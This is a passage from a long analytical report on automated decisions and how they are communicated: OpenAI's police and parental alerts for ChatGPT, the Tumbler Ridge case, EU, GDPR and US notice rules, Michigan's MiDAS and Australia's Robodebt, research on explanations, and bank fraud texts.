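Reports to the police go through more stages than the other alerts. Most cases of possible violence end with the first review and stay between OpenAI and the user. If the reviewer sees signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the overall risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

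The words "credible" and "imminent" each exclude some cases. If a user writes about attacking a particular school next Friday and describes a weapon they own, a reviewer could reasonably call the risk credible and imminent. Another user might return to violent scenarios for weeks without ever naming a place or a date. That risk might be credible, but nothing in the conversations shows that it is imminent.

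OpenAI treats contacting the police as a last resort for teenagers at risk of suicide. When it launched its parental controls, it said it was working out when to contact emergency services, for example when there is an imminent threat to life and it can't reach a parent.

OpenAI sets a higher threshold for alerting the police than for alerting parents, which makes sense given what each might do after a false alarm. A parent will usually have an awkward talk with their child, while police officers may arrive armed at the home of someone who was writing a thriller. OpenAI therefore tolerates more false alarms to parents, and it also accepts missing more cases in which the police should have been alerted.

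### Tumbler Ridge

One such miss preceded a deadly shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI's software had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, two days after a meeting with him and other ministers.

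Staff reviewed the account to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether the company should tell the police. They decided that the user had broken the rules, and OpenAI closed the account. O'Leary writes that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police, and nobody referred the case.

The software correctly flagged the account and a human reviewer confirmed the flag, so neither an oversight nor automation bias explains the outcome. The account met the company's threshold for a ban but not its higher threshold for a referral, which required evidence of an imminent plan. More reviewers or more time per case might therefore have led to the same decision. However, the letter is the company's own version of events and doesn't disclose the conversations, so outsiders can't judge whether another reviewer would have read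 them differently.

The ban also ended the use of the one account that OpenAI had reason to watch. OpenAI had a system meant to catch people who return after a ban, but it discovered the perpetrator's second account only after the perpetrator's name became public.

OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria for going to the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can treat the danger as imminent. O'Leary says that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. That claim is easy to make now that the outcome is known. A fairer test would give reviewers the old conversations mixed with similar ones that led to no attack, without telling them which are which.

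According to the letter of 26 February 2026, OpenAI began revising the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that the work started before the shooting. If the new criteria were in force by then, reviewing accounts banned under the old ones could have led OpenAI to this user. OpenAI doesn't say in the letter whether it reviewed them. When an operator corrects its system only for future cases, decisions made under the old rule stand unless someone reopens them.

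O'Leary also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of people who open new accounts after a ban, and periodic checks of the software's thresholds. The threshold checks matter because reviewers see only the conversations that the software flags, so a more flexible rule for reviewers has no effect on the ones it misses.

The shooting has also led to lawsuits against OpenAI. The company's statement that it would refer the account today helps the plaintiffs argue that a referral was possible, but it doesn't settle whether the earlier threshold was unreasonable at the time, when staff had to apply it to many users who would never hurt anyone. Because mass shootings are so rare, even careful reviewers will confirm many false flags, so a lower threshold means the police will visit more harmless people.

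### Common Sense Media's test of the parental alerts

Parents can't easily find out whether the alerts work, since most will never have a reason to get one. Common Sense Media tested them with invented teenagers and published the results in October 2026. Its researchers created more than a dozen free ChatGPT accounts with no history, set the users' ages to teenage years and linked each account to a parent's before the first conversation.

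The testers played four characters. Amara, 14, lives with an abusive father and talks about ending her life. Priya, 13, has a history of self-harm and asks how to hurt herself more seriously. Vivian, 17, is restricting her food after an earlier stay in residential treatment, and Elise, 16, has been purging for a year. The testers ran each character on separate ChatGPT accounts, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to 45 minutes, and up to an hour for two of the characters. The disclosures were explicit from the first few exchanges, but no parent account received an alert.

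The organisation spent weeks testing ChatGPT's answers about mental health on two accounts, one before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and one after it. Alerts arrived on both accounts. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline.

| Account | Prompts | Prompts that called for a crisis resource | Alerts | When they came |
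|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 13, before the launch | 990 | 541 | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| Age 13, after the launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

Three of the four alerts concerned suicide or self-harm, and one concerned disordered eating. Neither of the two later alerts gave the time of the conversation, and no further alert followed either one, although the testers kept writing about the same subjects. Common Sense Media concludes that the alerts seem to depend on a build-up of worrying conversations, not on how serious any one of them is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework all year and mentions suicide for the first time would be no better protected than the new accounts were.

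OpenAI disputes the test. Its spokesperson Eric Porterfield told NPR that the researchers "didn't wait long enough to activate the linked accounts" (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). The parent's and teenager's accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. OpenAI told Tech Times UK that it uses this time to confirm the parent's identity, so that it doesn't connect a child to the wrong adult or to someone dangerous. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than three hours and still produced no alerts. It also notes that OpenAI added the waiting time to a help page only afterwards.

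The objection weakens the test considerably but doesn't invalidate it. If twelve accounts were properly active and each was an independent trial, a system that caught 22 percent of such conversations would still send no alerts about one time in twenty. Twelve accounts without an alert would therefore be good evidence that the system misses most of these conversations. But Common Sense Media doesn't say how many accounts had been linked for long enough. If only four had, the same reasoning allows a detection rate of up to 53 percent.

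The waiting time doesn't explain the results on the older accounts, where one alert came three days after the first serious disclosure. It is still a weakness, because some parents will link accounts on the evening they start to worry, and the alerts won't work for the next few hours.

The theory about account history is plausible but unproven. OpenAI has written that some risks become clear only from a pattern across conversations. However, the accounts that produced alerts also differed from the rest in other ways. They were paid accounts, all registered to 13-year-olds, and the testers had used them for weeks, so the waiting time had long passed. To isolate the effect of history, the researchers would need to run the same conversation in new and old accounts of the same type, all linked for at least a day.

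The figure of two alerts for 450 prompts isn't a detection rate. Many of the prompts concerned conditions such as psychosis, for which OpenAI offers no alerts, and a helpline number is appropriate in far more situations than a message to a parent. A system could also reasonably send one alert for ten related prompts from the same child on the same afternoon.

The test also doesn't show where the process failed. The software may not have flagged the conversations, or the reviewers may have dismissed them, perhaps because they looked like tests. An outsider testing Trusted Contact could tell which had happened. If the tester got no warning, the software hadn't flagged the conversation. If the tester got a warning but no alert was sent, the reviewers had probably dismissed it. The parental system doesn't warn teenagers, which makes it harder to check as well as less open.

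ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI. The organisation also advised on the parental controls in 2025, and Robbie Torney, who runs its AI programmes, called them "a good starting point" in OpenAI's announcement. If anything, these ties would give the organisation a reason to be lenient, but it rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

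### Who falls outside the system

Even alerts that worked perfectly would reach only some families. In *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media argues that most families get no benefit from parental controls, since people have tended to find such tools on social media confusing or not to use them. Fortune (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive as saying that the teenage version should be safe "even if you don't use parental controls". That may hold for filters on what ChatGPT writes, but alerts can't reach parents who haven't set up the controls.

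The alerts also don't cover teenagers who claim to be adults. OpenAI uses software to estimate users' ages, and Common Sense Media tried to trigger it with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects like middle-school homework and locker combinations, and sometimes stated that they were 13. ChatGPT's answers referred to that age, but none of the accounts moved to the teenage version.

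### Alerts from other services

Other companies make different choices about speed and human review. Common Sense Media also tested AI mental health apps designed for teenagers and found that similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Such an app has far fewer users than ChatGPT, which more than a billion people use each week to ask about everything from algebra to crime novels. The app's users all came to it to discuss their mental health, so its staff can expect a larger share of alarming messages to be real. They can also know the parents in advance.

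Meta's Instagram alerts depend on a count of a teenager's searches, so software can send them without anyone reading anything. This is fast, and no stranger has to look at what the teenager wrote. But a person reading a conversation can often tell whether a girl is thinking about suicide, worried about a friend or writing an essay, which software can't do from a count of searches. Meta's alert also protects some of the teenager's privacy because it can reveal no more than a type of search.

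In 2025, Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, gave parents information about teenagers' usage but no alerts about particular subjects such as suicidal thoughts, according to the article that Awesome Capital reposted. Nobody needs to review a usage summary before it is sent, because it includes no judgment about the teenager's state of mind. But a parent could read that their child spent three hours a day on the service without learning that the child was having suicidal thoughts.

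### Missed danger, false alarms and exposure at home

OpenAI argues for sending alerts in doubtful cases because it's "better to act and alert a parent so they can step in". If a reviewer wrongly withholds an alert, the teenager may die or suffer lasting injury, while a wrong alert usually leads to a painful conversation. Parents can also take their child to a doctor, remove dangerous objects from the house and stay in the room, none of which a chatbot can do. The argument is stronger for eating disorders, because someone like Elise goes to great lengths to hide her symptoms from her family, who may have no other way of finding out.

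This reasoning implies a ratio between the harm of a missed crisis and the harm of a false alarm, although OpenAI hasn't given one. If a missed crisis is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, alerting the parent minimizes expected harm whenever the chance of a real crisis exceeds 2 percent. Near that threshold, 49 of every 50 alerts would be false. Anyone who finds that too many has to accept that a missed crisis does less harm than assumed or that an alert does more.

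There are good reasons to set a higher threshold. The calculation assumes that a parent will help, but some parents are the cause of the crisis. In Common Sense Media's test, Amara wrote that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The organisation counts the missing alert as a failure, but a reviewer who read the whole conversation would have had a serious reason not to contact him. A teenager who mentions a pregnancy or a same-sex relationship while describing their distress may face a similar danger. OpenAI leaves such details out of the alert, but a parent who demands to see the phone could still find them.

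Teenagers whose parents never get a message also lose privacy, because reviewers read conversations that they then dismiss. In the parental system, neither the teenager nor the parent may ever find out. If teenagers come to expect this, some will unlink their accounts, register as adults or stop mentioning suicide to ChatGPT. The alerts would then miss the teenagers they are meant to help, who might also lose the advice ChatGPT often gives to see a doctor or talk to an adult.

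A human check before sending is the best available answer to most of these problems, because only someone who reads the context can spot the song lyric or the violent father. But the check can delay an alert by up to an hour, or longer if the reviewers fall behind. Until then, the teenager has only ChatGPT's reply to rely on, and that reply may not name a crisis line. Common Sense Media compared replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm that called for help, and found that the share naming a crisis line fell from 88 percent before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens to 77 percent after it. The organisation cautions that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teenage version may not be the cause.

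OpenAI could keep the alerts and still reduce the danger at home. Trusted Contact lets an adult choose a friend instead of a violent relative, and it warns the user before sending an alert so that they can speak to the friend first. If teenagers had the same choice, Amara could name an aunt or a school counsellor, but OpenAI lets her link to only one parent or guardian, and she lives with her father.

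## What the notice says and whether it arrives

Nobody can appeal against an alert to a parent, so leaving out the details doesn't weaken anyone's objection. People who lose an account, a loan or a benefit can usually object, but they need to know what they are objecting to, and the notice has to reach them in time.

### What a person needs in order to object

A usable notice covers six points:

1. The decision: what the operator did, to which account or application, from what date and for how long.
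2. The facts the operator relied on, such as a particular post, payment or debt.
3. The rule it applied, and why those facts break it.
4. The part software played, and whether an employee checked the result.
5. The deadline for objecting.
6. The route of appeal, including what evidence would help.

Belo's email from Anthropic left out the facts and the specific rule, so Molina could say only that Anthropic was wrong.

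In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) derives a longer list of ten questions by asking what a reader could no longer do if a record left each one unanswered. Some of the additions would improve many notices. A customer whose bank blocks a payment may think the bank has accused them of a crime, so it helps to state what the decision does not establish. It also helps to state what would end the restriction, such as updating an expired registration.

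A typical vague notice might read like this invented example:

> Your account has been disabled. Our systems detected activity that violates our usage policy. If you believe this is a mistake, please contact us.

A usable version for a fictional payments company would be longer:

> We closed Example Payments' account on 3 November 2026. All 60 of your users have lost access. On 1 and 2 November, someone using the account asked for 4,100 card numbers that would pass a bank's checks. Section 4 of our usage policy bans help with payment fraud. Software flagged these requests. An employee read 40 of them and confirmed the closure. We have not concluded that your company committed a crime. If you needed the numbers for a lawful purpose, such as testing your own fraud filter, please send us evidence, for example the test plan. You can appeal until 3 February 2027 at the address below, without logging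 in. An employee who took no part in the first decision will reply within 14 days. You can download your files until the appeal deadline.

The company can now recognise its own test and send the plan, or discover that somebody has stolen an employee's password. It also learns that the reviewer read only 40 of the 4,100 requests, which might be worth raising in the appeal. The notice doesn't reveal how the software recognised the requests or how many it took to trigger the flag.

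### The EU's statement of reasons

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to this list. It applies when hosting services, which store material for their users, remove or demote content, stop payments, or suspend an account because of illegal content or a breach of their terms. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a copy of the provision, lists what the statement of reasons must contain: the restriction and its duration, the facts relied on, any use of automated means, the legal or contractual ground, why the content falls under that ground, and the options for redress. Article 17 doesn't list the deadline for a complaint as a separate item.

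The statement must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" and must allow the user to make effective use of the redress options. One way to test the second requirement is to check whether two users with completely different posts would get the same text. If they would, the text probably doesn't help either of them argue their case.

Online platforms must also send their statements to a public database run by the European Commission, which listed more than 4.7 billion of them by mid-November 2026. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the database leaves out redress options because they matter only to the person who receives the statement, so researchers can't use it to find out whether users learned how to appeal. Entries may also lack details that were in the user's notice, because platforms remove personal data before sending them.

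### What researchers found in the EU database

The early entries were mostly boilerplate. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 131 million statements from November 2023. Platforms cited their own terms of service in 99.8 percent of them, and in 99.9 percent they left blank the optional field for a link to the rule or law.

The mandatory field for facts was full of templates. In 99.5 percent of its statements, Google Shopping used the same general description of the kinds of information it considers. TikTok wrote "The decision was taken pursuant to own-initiative investigations" in 98.5 percent of its statements. A reader can learn from that sentence how TikTok came to look at a video, but not what was in it. Facebook and Instagram each used only two texts, one for content and one for accounts, although the field allows thousands of characters.

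AliExpress was an exception. It told some sellers, for example, that they had selected the wrong brand name for a particular product, which a seller can check in seconds. But its entries were mostly in Chinese, so they were of little use to sellers who can't read it.

Brandes's small study suggests that the problem persists. Brandes took 25 statements from 25 platforms, had a language model grade them against the ten questions and checked the grades. In 18 of the 25, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, and a stricter reading raised that to 24. The best entry named the two permissions that a browser extension had requested but didn't use. One platform had filled the mandatory facts field with "VIDE", French for "empty". The study can't give a reliable rate for the whole database, because 23 of the statements came from a single day and no independent person repeated the grading,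 but it shows that a platform can complete the form without giving a reason.

The form also makes it easy to give vague answers. Platforms choose one of 17 high-level categories for each decision, and Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that these overlap. The catch-all category for other violations of a platform's terms has subcategories for nudity and age restrictions, which other categories also cover. A platform can therefore truthfully choose the catch-all even when a more informative category would fit.

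In the largest recent study, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked whether the platforms' figures agree with each other. They compared all 630 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own summary reports, which had to follow a common EU format for the first time.

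| Platform | Actions under its own terms, in the database | The same actions, in its report | Median delay before a database entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million | Not stated |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million | 17.6 days |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million | None |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.2 million | 30.0 million | Generally one day |
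| X | None | 20.9 million | 30.9 days |

Snapchat, YouTube and X together reported nearly 70 million more actions taken on their own initiative than they entered in the database. A platform could have told the user but failed to send the Commission a copy, so the gap doesn't prove that 70 million users got no notice. But nobody outside the company can check what those users received.

Information about whether software was used is also unreliable. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summaries but labelled no database entry as fully automated. X marked almost all its entries as involving no automation, even though it had supposedly dealt with the posts on the day they appeared. Like Uber's drivers, users who get the same labels may not realise they have a reason to ask for human review.

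Trujillo and colleagues scored each platform's reporting from 1 to 5. X got 1.0 for the database and 4.7 for its summary report. The gap suggests that separate teams produce the two, and that X was able to describe its moderation properly in the summary report.

### The explanation owed under the GDPR

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision about them. The operator has to provide general information when it collects the data, but people usually have to ask for an explanation of a particular result. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22) sets out how much the operator has to explain.

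A mobile phone company refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that heard the case, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy, while the actual profile led to the opposite result.

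An expert appointed by that court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The list would have let her check whether the agency had treated her like everyone else. The CJEU focused on whether she could understand the explanation. The operator has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because most people could not use it.

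The court suggested that an operator could explain how far different data would have changed the result. For example, it might say that the applicant would have got the contract with two more years at the same address. This is easy to understand, but it can hide a mistake. If the file also contains somebody else's debt, an applicant told only about the address will wait two years without disputing the debt. The explanation works best together with a copy of the data, which the GDPR lets people request separately.

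Dun & Bradstreet had invoked trade secrets. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), when an operator submits such a claim to the data protection authority or a court, that body decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. But few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for as long as CK did. CK won a final decision against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it more than five years later.

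### Specific reasons for a refused loan in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan, whether a person or a program made the decision. A lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant. The lender can include the reasons in the notice or explain there how to request them.

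A lender's reasons for refusing credit must be specific and must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). Under Regulation B, it isn't enough for the lender to say "you did not reach the qualifying score" or to cite its internal policies. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, a separate law requires the lender to name the agency that supplied the report, so that the applicant can get a copy and dispute errors.

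The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, had issued two circulars on how this applies to complex models. In the first, from 2022, the bureau said that a lender can't omit the reasons because its algorithm is too complicated to explain. In the second (CFPB, 2023), it said that lenders using AI may not pick a reason from the bureau's sample form if it doesn't match the real one. For example, a lender that cut a customer's credit because of the shops they used could not just write "purchasing history".

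The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* dates the first withdrawal to 12 May, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second among the documents withdrawn that month. The duty remains because the withdrawal didn't change the underlying laws and regulations (National Consumer Law Center, 2025). A lender that gives a false reason still breaks the rules, but applicants can no longer cite current guidance that addresses their exact situation.

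In April 2026 the CFPB also amended Regulation B, effective 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. But one affects what applicants can do with those reasons by removing the "effects test", under which a policy could count as discriminatory because of its results even if the lender did not intend to discriminate.

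Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a May 2026 CFPB circular that supposedly restates the duty for AI models. The description closely resembles the withdrawn 2022 circular, and Liput may have confused the two, so lenders and applicants should not rely on this account without finding the 2026 circular itself.

The table compares the three models with what a person needs.

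| | EU statement of reasons | GDPR explanation | US credit refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the person gets it | When the restriction starts | Usually on request | Generally within 30 days, though reasons may take a request |
| Facts | The facts relied on | Which personal data the operator used and how | The main factors behind the refusal |
| Rule | The legal or contractual ground, and why it applies | The procedure and principles applied | No separate requirement |
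| Part played by software | Yes | Yes | No requirement |
| Way to object | Redress options | A right to contest the decision | No general right of appeal |

American loan applicants may get the most useful facts about a decision but still depend on the lender's goodwill to have it reviewed. Users of European platforms have better means of objecting, but may have to base their objection on a sentence that could apply to any post.

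### How notices fail to arrive

The choice of channel matters most when the decision cuts off access to it. People who are locked out of an account can't read a message inside the app, and people who lose their job also lose their work email. Letters can go to old addresses. A push alert can be dismissed with one swipe, and people who get many routine alerts may overlook the important one. Text messages arrive quickly, but one that reports an account problem and asks the recipient to click a link looks like a scam.

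Timing can also make an appeal impossible in practice. If a letter takes five days to arrive and the operator counts a ten-day deadline from the date on the letter, half the time has gone before the person opens it. Someone in hospital or abroad for a fortnight loses all ten days. An operator can avoid this by counting from confirmed receipt, or by accepting late objections from people who didn't get the message. The Digital Transformation Agency says it may be appropriate to notify people before the decision, which gives them a chance to correct a mistake before it harms them.

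Some restrictions come with no notice. Article 17 applies only if the service has the user's electronic contact details, and it exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which mainly means spam. Banks that report a customer for suspected money laundering are often legally barred from telling them. Platforms can also hide an account from search results without telling its owner, a practice known as *shadow banning*. Article 17 covers shadow banning, and in July 2024 an Amsterdam court held that X had breached the article by restricting the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, without an adequate statement of reasons.

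An operator can often tell that a message has failed. Emails bounce, letters come back, and online accounts record the last login. The operator should check these signs before it treats silence as an answer.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency treated a claimant's failure to respond as proof of fraud. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' records. When it found a discrepancy, it could decide the case without involving an employee.

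*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a 2019 federal appeals court decision, describes the process as the claimants alleged it. MiDAS sometimes spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, so somebody who had worked for the first month and then lost the job would appear to have earned money while claiming benefits. The system then put a multiple-choice questionnaire in the person's online account with the agency and allowed ten days for a reply. Many people had stopped claiming benefits long before and had no reason to log in. If they didn't answer, the system found that they had committed fraud.

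The questionnaire didn't explain what had aroused suspicion, so even people who saw it in time could hardly clear up the matter. The agency then demanded repayment of the benefits, a penalty of up to four times that amount, and interest. It took money from wages and tax refunds, and for some people this was the first sign that anything was wrong.

The agency later reviewed the decisions it had made up to August 2015. Robert Charette gives the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018).

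| How the agency found fraud | Cases | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Cases with human involvement had a much lower error rate than cases without it, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Employees still took part in nearly 10,000 false findings. An employee who had only the software's calculation and an unanswered questionnaire would have seen nothing in the person's favour.

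Silence is weak evidence of fraud. Suppose the software flags 1,000 people, 100 of whom have committed fraud. If 80 percent of the guilty and 60 percent of the innocent don't answer, the silent group contains 80 guilty people and 540 innocent ones, so only about 13 percent of them committed fraud. A second letter to a current address would have cost little compared with the harm.

The agency had refunded about $21 million by August 2017. In 2022 Michigan's supreme court confirmed that the people affected could sue the state for damages for violating their constitutional rights, and later that year the state agreed to settle for $20 million. Some of those accused had gone bankrupt in the meantime, which compensation could not undo.

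### Australia's Robodebt

Most people sent a letter under Australia's Robodebt scheme received it, but they had to disprove a debt that the government had never properly established. The scheme went into full operation in 2016 and checked whether people on benefits had reported their income correctly. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. The software divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the income for every fortnight.

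A student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then earn nothing in the second half while claiming benefits and correctly reporting no income. The software averages the A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. It therefore attributes A$13,000 of income to the 13 fortnights on benefits and calculates a debt.

The letter asked the recipient to confirm or correct the income information. If they didn't respond, or couldn't find payslips from several years before, the department used the average. Before the scheme, department staff often contacted the employer for the missing details. Under the scheme, the recipient had to get them, sometimes when the employer no longer existed.

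In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, reported that early letters left out the telephone number of the team that could help. The letters also did not clearly explain that the department would average the income of anyone who did not supply details. A recipient could confirm a correct annual figure and unknowingly agree to a false debt produced by the averaging.

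Other people never saw a letter. Deanna Amato learned of a debt of about A$2,750 only when the government took her tax refund, because the letters had gone to an old address. She went to court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that averaging alone could not establish her debt.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected around A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each. It gave up the debts, refunded the money and paid A$112 million in the settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The debt figures cover claims without a lawful basis, so they may include some people who really were overpaid, but the averages don't show how many.

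In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to summon witnesses, called the scheme "crude and cruel". Its recommendations included a proper legal framework for automated decisions by government. The Digital Transformation Agency says the Attorney-General's Department is leading that work. The agency's guidance on notices supplements existing law.

A better letter would have added, "We assumed that you earned A$1,000 in each fortnight, including those in which you told us you earned nothing." Most recipients could then have seen the mistake at once. But they would still have had to prove their real income, so the government also needed to drop the rule that an unanswered letter established the debt.

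### Whether explanations help people to spot mistakes

People may accept a decision more readily if it comes with a reason, even one that adds no information. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes an experiment in which someone asked to go first at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60 percent of people agreed to a request without a reason, 93 percent agreed when the person added "because I have to make copies", and 94 percent agreed when the person said they were in a hurry. With 20 pages, 24 percent agreed whether the person gave no reason or said they had to make copies, and 42 percent agreed when the person said they were in a hurry.

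"Because you violated our policy" is a similar kind of reason. The experiment suggests that it might satisfy someone whose comment was removed but not someone who lost their income. But the experiment involved a favour between strangers, and users may react differently to an operator that has power over them.

Explanations of a computer's advice have a mixed record. In experiments that Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues report in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested explanations with people who classified reviews or answered law school admission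 test questions with an AI's help. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

In five studies with 731 people, who mostly solved mazes with an AI's help, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues found that people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when explanations made checking an answer much easier than doing the task alone (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023). By this standard, "you owe A$900 to a phone company" is a good explanation because the applicant knows whether it is true, while "our model considered 40 factors" gives them nothing to check.

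These participants judged flats, reviews and mazes, not decisions about themselves. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues came closer by asking 267 people about a loan decision. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a way to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either judgment. But the study measured how fair the process seemed. An operator could improve that impression with a friendly letter that doesn't help anyone find a mistake.

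A lender could test its notices more directly by randomly sending each refused applicant one of two versions. Suppose it refuses 10,000 people and 500 of the refusals are wrong. With a vague notice, 10 percent of the wrongly refused appeal, as do 5 percent of the rest. With a specific notice, 40 percent of the wrongly refused appeal, and the rate for the rest stays the same. Total appeals rise only from 525 to 675, while appeals from the wrongly refused rise from 50 to 200. A manager who looked only at the workload might prefer the vague notice because it produces 150 fewer appeals.

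### How much secrecy the risk of evasion justifies

Operators have a serious reason for saying little, because explanations can help people evade detection. If a bank tells a fraudster that it blocks the third transfer to a new account in the same hour, the fraudster will stop at two. Spammers who learn which phrase was flagged can change it, and people who share images of child abuse can learn which files a service recognises. Each explanation may seem harmless, but an abuser with many accounts can collect them.

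This justifies secrecy about how the detection works, such as its thresholds, signals and weights. It is a much weaker argument against naming the post, the payment or the rule. People who broke a rule usually know what they did, so they learn little from the facts, while an innocent person may have no idea. The developer of the browser extension in Brandes's sample learned which two permissions to remove, and even a dishonest developer would have made the extension safer by removing them.

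Persistent abusers can also discover a simple threshold without any explanation. If a service bans accounts that send more than a certain number of messages an hour, and the limit is between 1 and 1,000, an abuser who halves the range with each attempt will find it in about ten tries. An honest customer has one account and can't experiment, so withholding the explanation hurts the customer more than the abuser. Software that combines hundreds of signals is harder to probe, and a detailed explanation of its decisions could reveal something valuable to abusers.

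Whether telling credit applicants what counted against them harms the lender depends on the factor. If applicants learn that unpaid debts count against them and pay them off, they become better borrowers. If they learn that the model favours people who apply from an expensive phone, they can borrow one to apply, and the lender loses a useful signal while their risk stays the same. But a lender that fears such disclosure should also consider whether it wants to refuse people because of their phones.

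Sometimes the facts have to stay secret temporarily, for example during a police investigation or when they would identify a victim who made a report. The operator can then immediately tell the person which rule was applied and how to appeal, and supply the facts later. Alternatively, an authority or court could examine the facts, as it does with trade secrets under C-203/22.

The exemption for spam in Article 17 shows how lawmakers can limit secrecy to the cases that need it. In other cases, an operator that withholds details to prevent evasion should be able to say which detail an abuser could exploit, and how. Anthropic could have named the rule it thought Belo had broken without disclosing any detection signals.

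## When the recipient is asked to check the result

Sometimes the operator lets the recipient decide the outcome. For example, a bank asks a customer whether they made a payment, or an AI agent asks its user for permission to delete a file. Belo and the Uber drivers were told only after the operator had made its decision.

### How a bank's fraud text works

Suppose a customer tries to buy a television in a town they have never visited. The bank's software scores the payment. If the score crosses a threshold, the bank holds or declines the payment and texts the customer to ask whether they made it. According to Bank of Texas' *Text Alerts*, replying "yes" lifts the block so the customer can run the payment again, and replying "no" leaves the block in place.

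The customer is an unusually good reviewer because they know whether they are making the payment. Asking them also costs the bank almost nothing. In the earlier calculation, where a review cost 0.3, the bank had reason to check payments with a fraud probability between about 0.03 and 0.7. If asking the customer costs 0.01, that range widens to between 0.001 and 0.99, so the bank gains by asking about almost any payment. The calculation leaves out the customer's time and how much attention they will have left for the next alert.

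Commonwealth Bank of Australia monitors more than 20 million payments a day and sends about 40,350 warnings through its app, according to CommBank's *AI war against 'one cent' family violence perpetrators* (2026). That is roughly one warning for every 500 payments, though some warnings may not be yes-or-no questions. The bank credits its anti-fraud work with a 20 percent fall in fraud losses over half a year.

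Figures on how customers respond are older and come from interested parties. Syniverse, a company that delivers such texts, reports that one American bank sent over 2 million in the first month and that 80 percent got a reply, which would leave about 400,000 unanswered. *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* (Marchini, 2018) estimated that wrongly suspected fraud affected about one consumer in 15 in 2017. Neither figure gives the share of alerts that were wrong. A bank could estimate that share by counting the "yes" replies, but banks seldom publish that number.

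### What happens if nobody replies

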